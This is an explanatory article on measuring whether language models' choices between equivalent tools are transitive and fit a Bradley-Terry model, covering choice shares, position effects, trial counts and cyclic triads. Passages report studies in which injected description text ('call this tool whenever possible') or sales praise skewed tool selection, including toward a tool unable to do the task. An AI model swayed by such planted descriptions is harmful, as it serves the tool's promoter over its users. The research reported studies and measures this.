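# Are language models' choices between tools transitive, and can a Bradley-Terry model predict them?

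## What does it mean to say that a language model prefers one tool to another?

A large language model produces only text, so it cannot send an email or fetch today's weather by itself. Developers write programs that do these things, describe them to the model, and run whichever one the model selects. Each of these programs is a tool, the tools offered in one request make up a toolset, and a model that works through a task by calling tools is an agent. Tool selection is the step at which the model picks one tool from the toolset. Often several tools could do the same job, and over many requests the model tends to pick some far more than others. Testing whether those picks form a ranking first requires a definition of preference.

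### From request to call

The host, which is the application between the user and the model, first assembles a request. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes the request's three parts: a system prompt (standing instructions supplied by the host), the list of tools, and the context, which includes what the user has just asked for.

The company that serves the model then turns the tool list into text. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the definitions go into the system message in a syntax OpenAI has trained the model on. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes much the same procedure for Claude. The model therefore receives each tool as a passage in a longer prompt, where it takes up space and comes before or after other passages.

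The model replies with a call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. For example, if asked about the weather in San Francisco, Claude might return the name `get_weather` and the location "San Francisco, CA". The host runs the code and sends the result back in a second request, and the model then either answers or calls another tool. By default, the model may also call no tool or several at once, so an experimenter who wants one choice per trial has to set that up.

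The model thus chooses a tool before any code has run, and it has little information to use. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that, across the main calling protocols, the model receives three things for each tool: its name, its description, and its parameter schema, which lists the inputs that the tool accepts and their types. A minimal email tool might be named `send_email`, with the description "Send a new email." and three required text fields, `to`, `subject` and `body`. The details vary slightly. For instance, Anthropic lets developers add example inputs, and a host that combines tools from several sources may put a prefix before each name, as the Model Context Protocol specification advises, because two sources may each offer a tool named `search`. The model is not given a tool's speed, price or error rate unless the description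 mentions them, and the protocols do not restrict what a description may claim.

### Why so many tools do the same thing

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Developers can use it to publish servers, which are small programs that offer one or more tools to any compatible host that connects. These developers don't coordinate with each other, so many of them write tools that do the same thing.

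Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP*, studied the duplication in detail using 367,174 tool records that Li and Gao had gathered from five public registries, the online directories where developers list their servers. With the help of an AI agent, they picked out the tools that send email and removed duplicates, which left 288 records. Of these, 169 share the name `send_email` if one ignores capitals, hyphens and the like, but they have 78 different sets of parameters. The most common set (`to`, `subject`, `body`, `cc`, `bcc`) covers only 14.8% of the 169, and 71 rare sets together cover more than half. The descriptions also do little to distinguish the tools, since about 65% are brief.

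The figure of 78 reflects any difference in field names, so a tool with `to` and a tool with `recipient_id` fall into separate sets even where they do exactly the same thing. Other differences change what a tool can do. For example, a tool without a `cc` field cannot copy anyone in.

Tools that do the same job are also common in a larger collection. In *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) extracted 1,328,233 tool specifications from source code and sorted most of them into 58,915 narrow capabilities. They grouped two tools together if both perform the same operation on the same kind of resource, whatever the provider or schema. Among the tools they could place, 98.5% had at least one such alternative and 74.1% had at least 20. For example, 18 tools send an email through Gmail, with names like `gmail_send`,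 `send_via_gmail` and `send_gmail_message`, some from companies and some from individuals. In a check on a random sample, about 85% of the pairs within a capability were comparable, so the percentages are probably a little too high.

Registry counts do not show how often an agent's toolset contains two equivalent tools, but there is at least one common way this happens. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes applications that search a large catalogue for the tools closest to the user's request and put that shortlist into the prompt. The closest matches to a request are likely to do the same thing.

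### Where one answer is right, and where none is

Most benchmarks of tool use test whether a model finds the correct tool, so each pick is right or wrong. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) set up such a case with a request to email 120 recipients and two email tools, one limited to 3 recipients and the other to 500. When neither listing contained sales language, the small model GPT-5.4-nano never picked the tool with the limit of 3. When that tool's description also included four kinds of praise, the model picked it in 20% of trials. Those picks were mistakes, and it would be odd to call them a preference for the smaller tool.

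It makes sense to say that a model prefers one tool to another only when both can do the task. If both tools can send the email, neither choice is wrong, so accuracy can't distinguish between the choices. Any regularity in what the model picks then comes from something other than the tools' capacity, such as the wording of the listings, their order, or what the model learned in training.

Two tools can be equivalent for one request and not for another. Li and colleagues offered five models two email tools that were identical except that one had an extra, optional `cc` field. When the request did not mention a copy, the models picked the tool with the extra field in 45% to 63% of trials. When the request asked for a copy to a second address, all five picked it in every valid trial, even when it was listed second.

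A model's preference between equivalent tools can also involve a good deal of guesswork about whether they are equivalent, because the experimenter knows what the tools do and the model has only the text. In another comparison, Li and colleagues renamed the field `to` as `recipient_id` in one of two otherwise matching tools. The renamed tool's share dropped to between 1% and 10%, depending on the model. When the field was renamed `receiver` instead, the share was between 35% and 51%. The gap between the tools largely disappeared when the corresponding fields of both carried the same explanatory description. The most likely explanation is that `recipient_id` suggests an account number, while the request supplies an email address, so the models were in effect judging which tool would work.

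### Preference as a choice share

A single pick is very weak evidence of a preference, because models usually generate text with some randomness, and a slight rewording of the request or a change in the order of the tools may change the result. A better measure is the choice share, the fraction of repeated trials in which the model picks a given tool from a given toolset. In this behavioural sense, a model prefers tool A to tool B if it picks A in more than half of the trials that offer a choice between them, across varied wordings and both orders.

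Blankenstein and colleagues measured shares of this kind for ten groups of five interchangeable tools, such as tools for weather forecasts or translation. They wrote 100 requests for each group and ran every request five times, rotating the list so that each tool came first once. A model with no preference would give each tool 20% of the picks, and none of the seven models came close to that on average. Depending on the model, between about 25% and 37% of the picks would have had to move to other tools to make the shares equal. The paper measures the same quantity that we call preference here, but calls it "bias", which adds a judgement that equal shares would be better.

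A share is meaningful only if a second measurement gives roughly the same result. The best evidence that it does comes from *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a company selling access to a model is really serving the one it advertises. The test gives a model 20 situations with equivalent tools (Gmail, Outlook or Yahoo for an email, say), samples 50 choices in each, and treats the resulting shares as a fingerprint. The fingerprints distinguished all 630 possible pairs among 36 openly available models, and every model matched a second sample of itself. Adding a hidden system prompt to five of the models, in three versions each, led to one false alarm in 15 tests. Choice shares are therefore a stable property of a model, at least when the toolset stays fixed. The test doesn't show whether they stay stable when the toolset changes.

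This definition doesn't refer to experience or intention, so it also fits a loaded die, which lands on six a stable share of the time. Li and colleagues likewise measured only which tool the models selected, and their explanation of the `recipient_id` result describes only behaviour.

### Three email tools

Suppose we want to compare three of the Gmail tools above. The simplest thorough way is a round robin, which offers the model each of the three pairs separately. Say the model picks `gmail_send` over `send_via_gmail` in 70% of trials, and `send_via_gmail` over `send_gmail_message` in 60%. The result for the third pair, `gmail_send` and `send_gmail_message`, determines whether the model's preferences are transitive. These figures and those below are invented for illustration.

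| Case | `gmail_send` over `send_via_gmail` | `send_via_gmail` over `send_gmail_message` | `gmail_send` over `send_gmail_message` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, and one number per tool fits | 70% | 60% | 78% |
| Ranking, but the numbers do not fit | 70% | 60% | 55% |
| Cycle | 70% | 60% | 40% |

In the bottom row, the model mostly picks the first tool over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. These choices form a cycle, so any ranking of the three tools puts some tool above another that beats it.

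The top row is the orderly case, in which a single number for each tool can explain all three results. This number is the tool's latent utility, called latent because we infer it from the choices and don't observe it directly. The model chooses the tool with the higher number more often, and a wider gap gives that tool a larger share. The Bradley-Terry model is a standard formula for converting these gaps into shares. Under this formula, shares of 70% and 60% in the first two pairs imply about 78% in the third.

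The middle row falls between the other two. Its tools can be ranked, with `gmail_send` at the top, but `gmail_send` beats the bottom tool by a smaller margin than it beats the middle one. No three scores can reproduce these margins under Bradley-Terry.

### Three questions, in order

The example illustrates the first two of three questions about a language model's choices between tools. The first is whether the choices form a ranking or run in cycles. The second is whether, if there is a ranking, a statistical model with one number per tool accounts for the actual shares. The third is whether the numbers that fit the pairs also predict what the language model picks from three or more tools.

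A yes to the first question leaves the second open, as the middle row of the table shows, because a ranking determines which tool wins each pair but not by how much. A yes to the second also leaves the third open. In the top row, the numbers fit the pairs exactly, and they imply shares of roughly 58%, 25% and 17% for a list of all three tools. But results from pairs don't logically constrain results from triples. For example, a model might favour whichever tool looks least like the rest. Neither tool in a pair is the odd one out, so this habit would not affect the round robin, but it could decide the choice among three.

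If the true shares contain a cycle, no model that gives each tool a single number, such as Bradley-Terry, can fit them exactly, because the tool with the higher number must be chosen more often in every pair. Such a model may still make roughly correct predictions. For example, a small cycle near the bottom of a list of 18 tools need not prevent it from identifying the tool that the language model picks most.

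The answers matter financially to tool developers, because more use means more revenue where providers charge per call. Faghih and colleagues added one sentence to a tool's description, calling the tool the most effective for its purpose and saying to call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B each used that tool more than seven times as often as an otherwise identical rival. A developer who tests a new description against two or three rivals would like to know how the tool will do against the others, and in lists of realistic length (OpenAI suggests fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn). The developer could predict this if a single number per tool captured the model's preferences. Otherwise, a gain over one rival might vanish when a third tool joins the list.

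Evaluators can test all 153 pairs of the 18 Gmail tools, but they cannot realistically test the more than 262,000 possible sets of two or more tools. They need a statistical model to predict choices from the untested sets, and the question is whether a model fitted to the pairs does this well enough.

Another reason, unrelated to markets, is that people may want to treat a language model's choices as evidence of its values, just as economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose. Tool calls seem well suited to this because they are actions rather than answers to a questionnaire. But the inference assumes that a stable ordering lies behind the choices, and a persistent cycle would be evidence against that. Even a perfectly consistent ranking would need interpretation. In the `recipient_id` comparison, a short field description removed most of the apparent preference, and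 it seems unlikely to have changed anything worth calling a value.

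## How should choices between two tools be measured?

A round robin of ten tools has 45 pairs, and each pair yields one choice share. The shares depend on the model, the order in which the tools are listed, the requests, and the sampling settings. List order alone can shift a share by far more than most preferences between equivalent tools do. A careless design can therefore produce a cycle or hide one, whatever the model prefers.

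### A round robin, step by step

1. Choose tools that can all do the same job, and check that they can. Blankenstein and colleagues drew on RapidAPI, an online marketplace for such services. They grouped services with similar descriptions, had GPT-4 flag any that could not do the shared task, and then inspected the groups by hand.
2. Write one set of requests and use all of it for every pair. The requests should vary in wording and detail but never name a tool or a provider. If each pair had its own requests, an apparent cycle might come from the change of requests.
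3. Choose the names deliberately. A study of real listings should keep the real ones. A study of descriptions or parameters needs neutral names, and should swap them between the two tools, because even a meaningless name may attract picks. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), which covers jokes and other items that are not tools, the experimenters forced a choice between every possible pair and gave the items random identifiers.
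4. Run every request in both orders, equally often.
5. Take several samples if the model's answers vary, each in a fresh session so that one choice cannot influence the next. Shuffle the trials, so that the pairs don't run one after another.
6. Fix the model version, the system prompt and the sampling settings. Blankenstein and colleagues found oddly large variation in one model's results and traced it to a silent update by the provider between runs. Shuffling spreads the damage from such an update over all pairs.
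7. Decide before the first trial which replies count as a choice.

### Which replies count

If the model calls neither tool, it has not chosen between them, so the trial should not count toward the choice share. The results should still report how many such trials there were. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, failed requests and missing calls made up at most 1.3% of trials in any configuration. By our calculation, that is too few to move a 50% share by one percentage point, whichever tool the model would have picked. If 20% of trials were missing, a measured share of 50% could mean a true share anywhere from 40% to 60%.

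Trials in which the model calls both tools need their own category. Counting only the first call would introduce a new order effect, and counting half a choice for each tool would make the model look more indifferent than it is. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by switching off parallel calls.

A call with wrong arguments still counts as a choice, because the model names the tool before it writes the arguments. In Wang's main experiments, 6% of replies (and up to 53% in one condition) hit a length limit while the model was still writing the arguments, but Wang could record every choice. Discarding those trials would have removed about half the data from one condition and little from the rest. The errors are still worth counting for each tool, because frequent mistakes with one tool suggest that the two are not equivalent for this model.

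The experimenter also has to choose between forced tool choice, which requires the model to call a tool, and automatic tool choice, which also lets it reply in words, for example to ask a question. Wang forced the call, and Li and colleagues left it automatic. Forcing gives complete data, but includes picks from trials in which the model would otherwise have called no tool. The automatic setting is closer to ordinary use, but it leaves gaps in the data that may fall mostly on unclear requests. Neither study ran both settings on the same pairs, so their results don't show how much the difference matters.

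### Temperature

At each step, a language model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or part of one) and draws one at random, favouring high scores. Temperature controls how random the draw is. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) states that when a choice takes a single token, the log-odds of A over B equal the gap between their scores divided by the temperature. If A's score is 0.4 higher, the model picks A in 60% of samples at temperature 1 and 69% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, it always picks A. A tool's name usually takes several tokens, so the formula is only a rough guide to choices between tools.

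At temperature 0, repeating a request with the tools in the same order adds almost no information, so any variation has to come from different requests and orders. A's share of the choices then depends on how many requests the model favours A for, regardless of how strongly. Suppose the model slightly favours A on 60% of requests, picking it in 55% of samples at temperature 1, and strongly favours B on the other 40%, picking A in only 5% of samples. A wins with 60% of the choices at temperature 0, but gets only 35% at temperature 1 and loses to B.

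It is better to sample choices for a Bradley-Terry model at the temperature the agent will run at, because Bradley-Terry uses the size of each margin as well as the winner. Temperature may not change the overall pattern much, though. When Blankenstein and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's temperature from 0 to 2, its extreme preferences softened but its favourites stayed broadly the same.

### Position effects

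Models often choose a tool because of its position in the list, which is the main obstacle to measuring these choices. When Wang gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, pairs of identical listings, each model picked the first listing in about 86% of trials. In an exploratory test with two identical neutral listings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the second in 79% of trials. Faghih and colleagues also found an order bias between identical tools, and position often determined the choice in Li and colleagues' two-tool trials.

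The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means running both orders equally often and averaging the two shares so that neither tool gains from its position. But the average alone can be misleading, as four hypothetical models show.

| Model's habit | A's share when first | A's share when second | Average | Order gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Always takes the first tool | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points |
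| Nearly always takes the first tool | 99% | 3% | 51% | 96 points |
| Prefers A and ignores order | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 points |

If both orders are used equally often, a model that always picks the first tool listed will pick each tool in exactly 50% of trials, about the same average as a model that picks at random. The results for each pair should therefore include the order gap (how much more often a tool is picked when listed first than when listed second) as well as the average.

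When a model almost always picks the tool listed first, a single trial can decide which tool wins a pair. Suppose an experimenter runs 50 requests with tools A and B in both orders, and the model picks the first tool in 99 of the 100 trials. In the remaining trial it picks B from second place, perhaps because one word of the request matches B's description. B then wins the pair by 51 to 49. One such trial in each of three pairs can create a cycle in which B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B.

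A significance test doesn't fully protect against this. The lean towards A in the third row of the table could be statistically significant even though order decided nearly every trial. Shares near 0% or 100% vary little from sample to sample, so with 784 trials the 51% has a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 0.5 points, compared with 1.8 points under the coin-tossing model.

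Averaging over the two orders also shrinks real preferences. Suppose a model would pick A in 60% of trials if order had no influence, but first place multiplies a tool's odds by 20 and second place divides them by 20. The model then picks A 97% of the time when it is first and 7% when it is second, which averages to only 52%. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) describes the same distortion in language models that judge answers. If a judge sometimes picks a slot regardless of content, balancing the orders still leaves the shares too close to equal. A matched placebo, a kind of control comparison, removed most of the distortion there. For tools, a simple control is to offer each tool against a copy of itself, which measures the effect of order without any preference between tools.

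Buchanan and Foster correct for position by averaging the log-odds from the two orders instead of the shares. In the example, this recovers the original 60%. The correction assumes that position adds the same amount to the log-odds in both orders. It fails for a model that always takes the first tool, because the log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite. A position term in the fitted model makes a similar correction.

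### Why equivalent tools are the hard case

Buchanan and Foster's experiments, published in July 2026, show how much the strength of a position effect depends on the options. The models chose between two investment portfolios rather than two tools. The portfolios were labelled A and B, and each had an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk). In one analysis, Buchanan and Foster showed seven openly available models each pair twice, swapping the portfolios' positions. They counted a choice as determined by position if the model took the same slot both times.

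When one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk, position determined none of the 1,260 comparisons. When the higher return came with higher risk, position determined 14%. When the two portfolios were about equally good according to the model's estimated preferences, position determined 42%, ranging from 27% for Gemma 2 to 59% for the larger of two Llama 3.1 models. The first portfolio was always labeled A, so part of the effect may come from the label.

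This is a problem for a round robin of equivalent tools, because the model has little reason to choose either one. Wang's results with actual tools mostly fit this pattern. For GPT-5.4-nano, the order gap was 72 points with identical listings, 47 points with differently worded but equivalent ones, and zero when only one tool covered the region or language in the request. But for GPT-5.4-mini, the gap was as large with equivalent listings as with identical ones.

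The direction of the position effect can also change. When Wang added praise to a tool whose numeric limit was too small for the request, GPT-5.4-nano strongly favoured the second slot. Measuring a model's position effect once, on one pair, and subtracting it from the results for all the others would therefore be a mistake.

Letting the model reason before it answers does not reliably reduce the position effect. When Buchanan and Foster tried this, the estimated effect grew in all four models they tested and reversed direction in one. We calculate that the smaller Llama 3.1 model would choose the first of two equally good portfolios about 93% of the time with reasoning, up from about 54% without it.

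### Preference and position in BiasBusters

*BiasBusters* measured the effects of tool and position separately, using lists of five tools instead of pairs. Rotating the lists let Blankenstein and colleagues count the picks both by tool and by position.

They summarised each set of shares by its total variation distance from equality, which is the fraction of picks that would have to move to make all shares equal. For K tools with shares P₁ to P_K, this is

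δ = ½ × (|P₁ − 1/K| + … + |P_K − 1/K|).

If one of five tools gets 60% of the choices and the others get 10% each, δ is 0.4. The maximum for five tools is 0.8, when one tool is chosen every time. The results below are averaged over the ten groups of tools.

| Model | Distance from equal shares, by tool | Distance from equal shares, by position |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
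| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

DeepSeek has the weakest preferences between tools and the strongest position effect, partly because of how the two are scored. A model that always took the first tool would score 0 by tool and 0.8 by position, and one that always took the same tool would score the reverse. Groups of tools differed in the same way. In some groups the models consistently chose one provider, as they all did for geocoding (turning addresses into coordinates), but they relied more on position where no tool stood out. A low score by tool may therefore mean that the position effect has hidden a preference.

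The five models other than GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA tended to favour the same tools. The best predictor of a tool's share was how closely its description resembled the request. But seven measurable features of the listings together explained less than 40% of the variation for every model.

Blankenstein and colleagues then altered the listings. Replacing the descriptions of the tools and their parameters with random text moved about 45% of Gemini's picks to other tools. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools moved 34% on average, but in one group the two tools traded places in popularity, while in another almost nothing changed. Scrambling the names had smaller and less predictable effects.

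Scrambling the tools' descriptions and parameters to remove their meaning also failed to make the choices even. Gemini's shares were further from equal than before. Meaningless text may not be neutral, so the protocol swaps even random names between tools.

Training can also create a preference. Further training Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-identification service raised that service's share of the model's choices from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training, and to 12.8% by the end. This was still below the 20% that equal shares would give.

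Blankenstein and colleagues offered Qwen3 235B sets of two, three or four tools drawn from a group of five sentiment-analysis tools. The measured preference and position effects both varied widely depending on which tools were in a set of two, but were steadier in sets of three or four. Results from a few pairs are therefore a poor guide to the other pairs, so a round robin needs to test every pair.

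### How many trials

Suppose the model's true share for A is 55%, and the experimenter wants to distinguish this from 50%. A common standard is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. Such a test finds a difference in 5% of cases where there is none, and detects a real 5-point difference in 80% of cases. To meet this standard, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, the multiple Wang also uses.

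The standard error of a share near 50% from n independent trials is 0.5/√n. Setting 2.8 × 0.5/√n equal to a margin of 0.05 gives √n = 28, so n = 784, or 392 trials in each order. Halving the margin quadruples the number of trials needed.

| True share | Trials per pair | Trials for 45 pairs (10 tools) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49 | 2,205 |
| 60% | 196 | 8,820 |
| 55% | 784 | 35,280 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 220,500 |

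These figures are our own approximations, and the one for 70% is especially rough. Detecting a 55% share in all 153 pairs of the 18 Gmail tools would take about 120,000 trials. Even then, a model with no preferences would falsely appear to prefer one tool in about two of 45 pairs, because each test has a 5% chance of error. Correcting for the number of tests requires more trials.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, but repeats of one request are not independent evidence about other requests. If the model picks A in 28 of 28 samples for "Email Kevin about the delivery", the experimenter has learned a lot about that request but little about email requests in general, because the cause may be a phrase that appears in no other request.

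When each request is run m times, a standard formula says n trials are worth n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the fraction of the variation in picks that comes from differences between requests. For example, 28 requests run 28 times each give 784 trials, which are worth about 212 independent trials if ρ is 0.1 and about 54 if ρ is 0.5. At temperature 0, ρ is close to 1, so they are worth about 28.

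One of Wang's exploratory experiments, which pooled 1,124 trials from five kinds of task to estimate the effect of sales language, shows how large the loss can be in real data. The 95% confidence interval was about 4 points wide when Wang treated the trials as independent, and about 16 points wide when Wang resampled whole kinds of task. By our calculation, the 1,124 trials gave about as much information as 84 independent ones, though five kinds of task are too few for a precise figure.

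For a given budget, new requests are therefore usually more useful than more repeats. The analysis should keep all trials of a request together, including both orders, for example by resampling whole requests to compute confidence intervals. More requests will not help if they all resemble one another, as they may when a single language model writes them from one prompt. Wording can matter a great deal. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment, an index of how equally Gemma 2 treated two identical options (1 means exactly equally) fell from 0.80 to 0.17 when they reworded the instructions.

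Experimenters can save trials by testing in two stages, as Buchanan and Foster suggest for choice experiments in general. The first round tests every pair with a moderate number of trials, perhaps 196. The second focuses on the pairs that came out near 50%, where the winner is still in doubt. The second round should use new requests, and its results should be tested separately, because pairs chosen for a close first result are no longer a random sample.

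## What counts as a consistent ordering, and how are cycles counted?

In a round robin, a model rarely picks the same tool in every trial of a pair. Under the textbook rule of transitivity, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. This rule does not cover a model that picks A over B in 70% of trials. Choice theorists have proposed several versions of the rule that use the percentage of trials in which each option is chosen, and the same data can satisfy one and violate another.

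### Three versions of transitivity

Let P(A, B) stand for the share of trials in which the model picks A from a toolset of A and B. Suppose that P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least ½. The versions differ in how large P(A, C) then has to be:

- weak stochastic transitivity: P(A, C) ≥ ½
- moderate stochastic transitivity: P(A, C) ≥ min(P(A, B), P(B, C))
- strong stochastic transitivity: P(A, C) ≥ max(P(A, B), P(B, C))

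The condition must hold for every set of three tools, whichever way they are labeled A, B and C. If A is chosen over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, A must be chosen over C at least 50% of the time under the weak version, 60% under the moderate version and 70% under the strong one. A share of 65% therefore satisfies the weak and moderate versions but not the strong one. A share of 55%, as in the middle row of the earlier table of Gmail tools, satisfies only the weak version.

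Weak stochastic transitivity means that the tools can be ranked so that each wins at least half of its trials against every tool below it. It ignores margins, so winning 51% of trials counts the same as winning 99%. The other two versions use the margins. The strong version matters most for the Bradley-Terry model, because win shares that violate it cannot come from that model.

### One utility plus noise

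Suppose each tool has a fixed utility, every choice adds fresh random noise to each utility, and the model picks the tool with the higher total. Suppose also that the noise terms are independent and come from the same continuous distribution (i.i.d.). Strong stochastic transitivity then follows in three steps.

1. P(A, B) depends only on the gap between the two utilities. It is ½ when the gap is zero, and it never falls as the gap widens in A's favour.
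2. If P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least ½, then A's utility is at least B's, and B's is at least C's. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as wide as either.
3. By the first step, P(A, C) is then at least as large as P(A, B) and at least as large as P(B, C).

The proof does not depend on the shape of the noise. It covers Bradley-Terry and also Thurstone's older model, which uses normally distributed noise.

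Strong transitivity depends on the noise having the same distribution for every tool. Suppose C's appeal varies much more from trial to trial than that of A or B. With independent normal noise, the model could pick A over B in 84% of trials, B over C in 57%, and A over C in only 69% (our calculation). These shares violate strong transitivity even though each tool has a fixed utility plus independent noise.

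The literature is often unclear on this point. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* uses "random utility model" only for scores with i.i.d. noise, and states that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. That is true of the i.i.d. family, but choice theorists also use the name for a much larger family, in which each choice maximises a utility drawn from a fixed joint distribution and the utilities of different tools may be correlated. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) restates Block and Marschak's theorem that, for choices from pairs, these models are equivalent to fixed probability distributions over rankings.

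### The Condorcet mixture

A distribution over rankings can violate even weak stochastic transitivity. The standard proof uses an example Condorcet found while studying elections in the eighteenth century. Suppose that before each choice the model draws one of three rankings, each with probability one third, and then picks the higher-ranked of the two tools on offer.

| Ranking drawn | A over B? | B over C? | C over A? |
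|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
| B, C, A | no | yes | yes |
| C, A, B | yes | no | yes |
| Resulting share | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose that on each trial a model draws one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB with equal probability and chooses whichever of the two tools on offer ranks higher. Every choice follows a ranking, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in two thirds of trials each, which is a cycle. This mixture is a random utility model, because the tools can be given utilities of 3, 2 and 1 in the order drawn. Random utility models in general therefore do not imply strong, moderate or weak stochastic transitivity.

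*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates the mixture with a professor who always meets a student at whichever of two places is closer. The professor teaches in a different building on each of three days, and over many weeks the choices between pairs of three meeting places form a cycle. Similarly, if three kinds of request each led a language model to rank tools differently, pooling the requests could produce a cycle that doesn't appear within any one kind.

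### The triangle inequality

Mixtures of rankings still have to obey a constraint. Any ranking with A above B and B above C also has A above C. The model must draw such a ranking with probability at least P(A, B) + P(B, C) − 1, because two events with those probabilities overlap by at least that much. P(A, C) cannot be smaller than this overlap, so

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

This is the triangle inequality. The Condorcet mixture reaches the limit exactly, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. If each tool instead beat the next in 70% of trials, the sum would be 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1, which is above the limit, so no distribution over rankings could produce those shares.

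Regenwetter and colleagues also describe a second professor, who chooses A over B in 90% of cases, B over C in 90%, and A over C in 70%. These choices satisfy weak transitivity, with A ranked first and C last, but they violate the triangle inequality, which here requires A to be chosen over C at least 80% of the time. Data can therefore fail either condition without failing the other.

| P(A, B) | P(B, C) | P(A, C) | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Triangle inequality |
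|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 78% | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| 70% | 60% | 65% | holds | holds | fails | holds |
| 70% | 60% | 55% | holds | fails | fails | holds |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | fails | fails | fails | holds |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | fails | fails | fails | fails |

Position effects can hide a violation. Suppose the second professor were a language model that picked whichever tool was listed first in half of all trials, regardless of what the tools were. Averaging over both list orders would turn 90%, 90% and 70% into 70%, 70% and 60%, which satisfy the triangle inequality comfortably. The majority choice in each pair would stay the same, so position effects are less likely to hide violations of weak transitivity.

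For up to five tools, some distribution over rankings reproduces the shares exactly when all the triangle inequalities hold. For six or more, the triangle inequalities are necessary but not sufficient. According to *Testing transitivity of preferences*, a full description takes 910 inequalities for six options, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight. For ten tools, an evaluator can check the 240 triangle inequalities. A clear violation of any one rules out random utility, but satisfying all 240 does not establish it. Algorithms that search directly for a suitable mixture of rankings don't need the full list of inequalities.

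### Counting cyclic triads

The usual measure of how far a round robin departs from a ranking is the number of cyclic triads, which are sets of three tools that form a cycle (Kendall and Babington Smith, 1940). Counting them requires only the winner of each pair. Larger cycles need no separate check, because a round robin that contains a cycle of any length also contains a cyclic triad.

Nobody has to inspect the triads one by one. In a triad that is not cyclic, exactly one tool beats both of the others. A tool with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triads, one for each pair of tools it beats. Subtracting all of these from the total number of triads leaves the cyclic ones. With n tools and win totals w₁ to wₙ, the result simplifies to

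d = n(n − 1)(2n − 1)/12 − ½ × (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

Ten tools form 120 triads, and the first term of the formula is 142.5. If the tools form a perfect ranking, their win totals run from 9 down to 0, the squares of those totals add up to 285, and d is 0. The number of cyclic triads is highest when wins are spread as evenly as possible, with five tools on 5 wins each and five on 4. The squares then add up to 205 and d is 40, so at most a third of the triads can be cyclic.

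The coefficient of consistence rescales the count to run from 0 to 1:

ζ = 1 − d/d_max,

where d_max is n(n² − 1)/24 for an odd number of tools and n(n² − 4)/24 for an even number. A ζ of 1 means that there are no cycles, and 0 means that there are as many as possible.

Kendall and Babington Smith's example was a dog choosing between six foods. Meat and chocolate each won four comparisons, biscuit, pear and cheese won two each, and apple won one. The formula gives 27.5 − 22.5 = 5 cyclic triads. The University of Tübingen's page on the method works through the same data. It gives a maximum of 8 cyclic triads for six foods, which makes ζ 0.375, and an average of 5 if the dog chose at random.

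Reversing just one of the dog's choices, apple over meat, would cut its cycles from 5 to 1. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, argued for counting inconsistent responses instead of triads. His measure is the smallest number of choices one must reverse to get a ranking, which is 2 for the dog. The two measures can differ widely. In a perfect ranking of ten tools, letting the last tool beat the first creates eight cyclic triads, while letting the third beat the first creates one. Slater's count is 1 in both cases. A report on tool choice should therefore list the pairs that cause cycles as well as the number of cycles.

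The coefficient ζ also depends on the number of tools. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, separate it into the fraction of triads that are cyclic and a factor that grows with the number of items, from 1 for three items towards 4. If a quarter of the triads are cyclic, ζ is 0.75 for three tools, 0.25 for ten and 0.15 for eighteen. The plain fraction is easier to compare between studies, as long as each study also reports the number of tools. It also works when an evaluator can test only some of the pairs. If those pairs are chosen at random, the fraction among triads with all three pairs tested is an unbiased estimate of the fraction among all triads, though testing half the pairs completes only about an eighth of the triads.

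The formula for d assumes that every pair has a winner, so the evaluator needs a rule for exact ties. Ties are possible because counterbalancing requires an even number of trials. With 196 trials and a true share of 50%, we calculate a 5.7% chance of a tie. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) extends the count to ties, but this changes the scale. For four items, the maximum number of inconsistent triads rises from 2 to 4. Running a few more trials on a tied pair is simpler, provided the evaluator fixes that rule in advance.

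### Majorities or single passes

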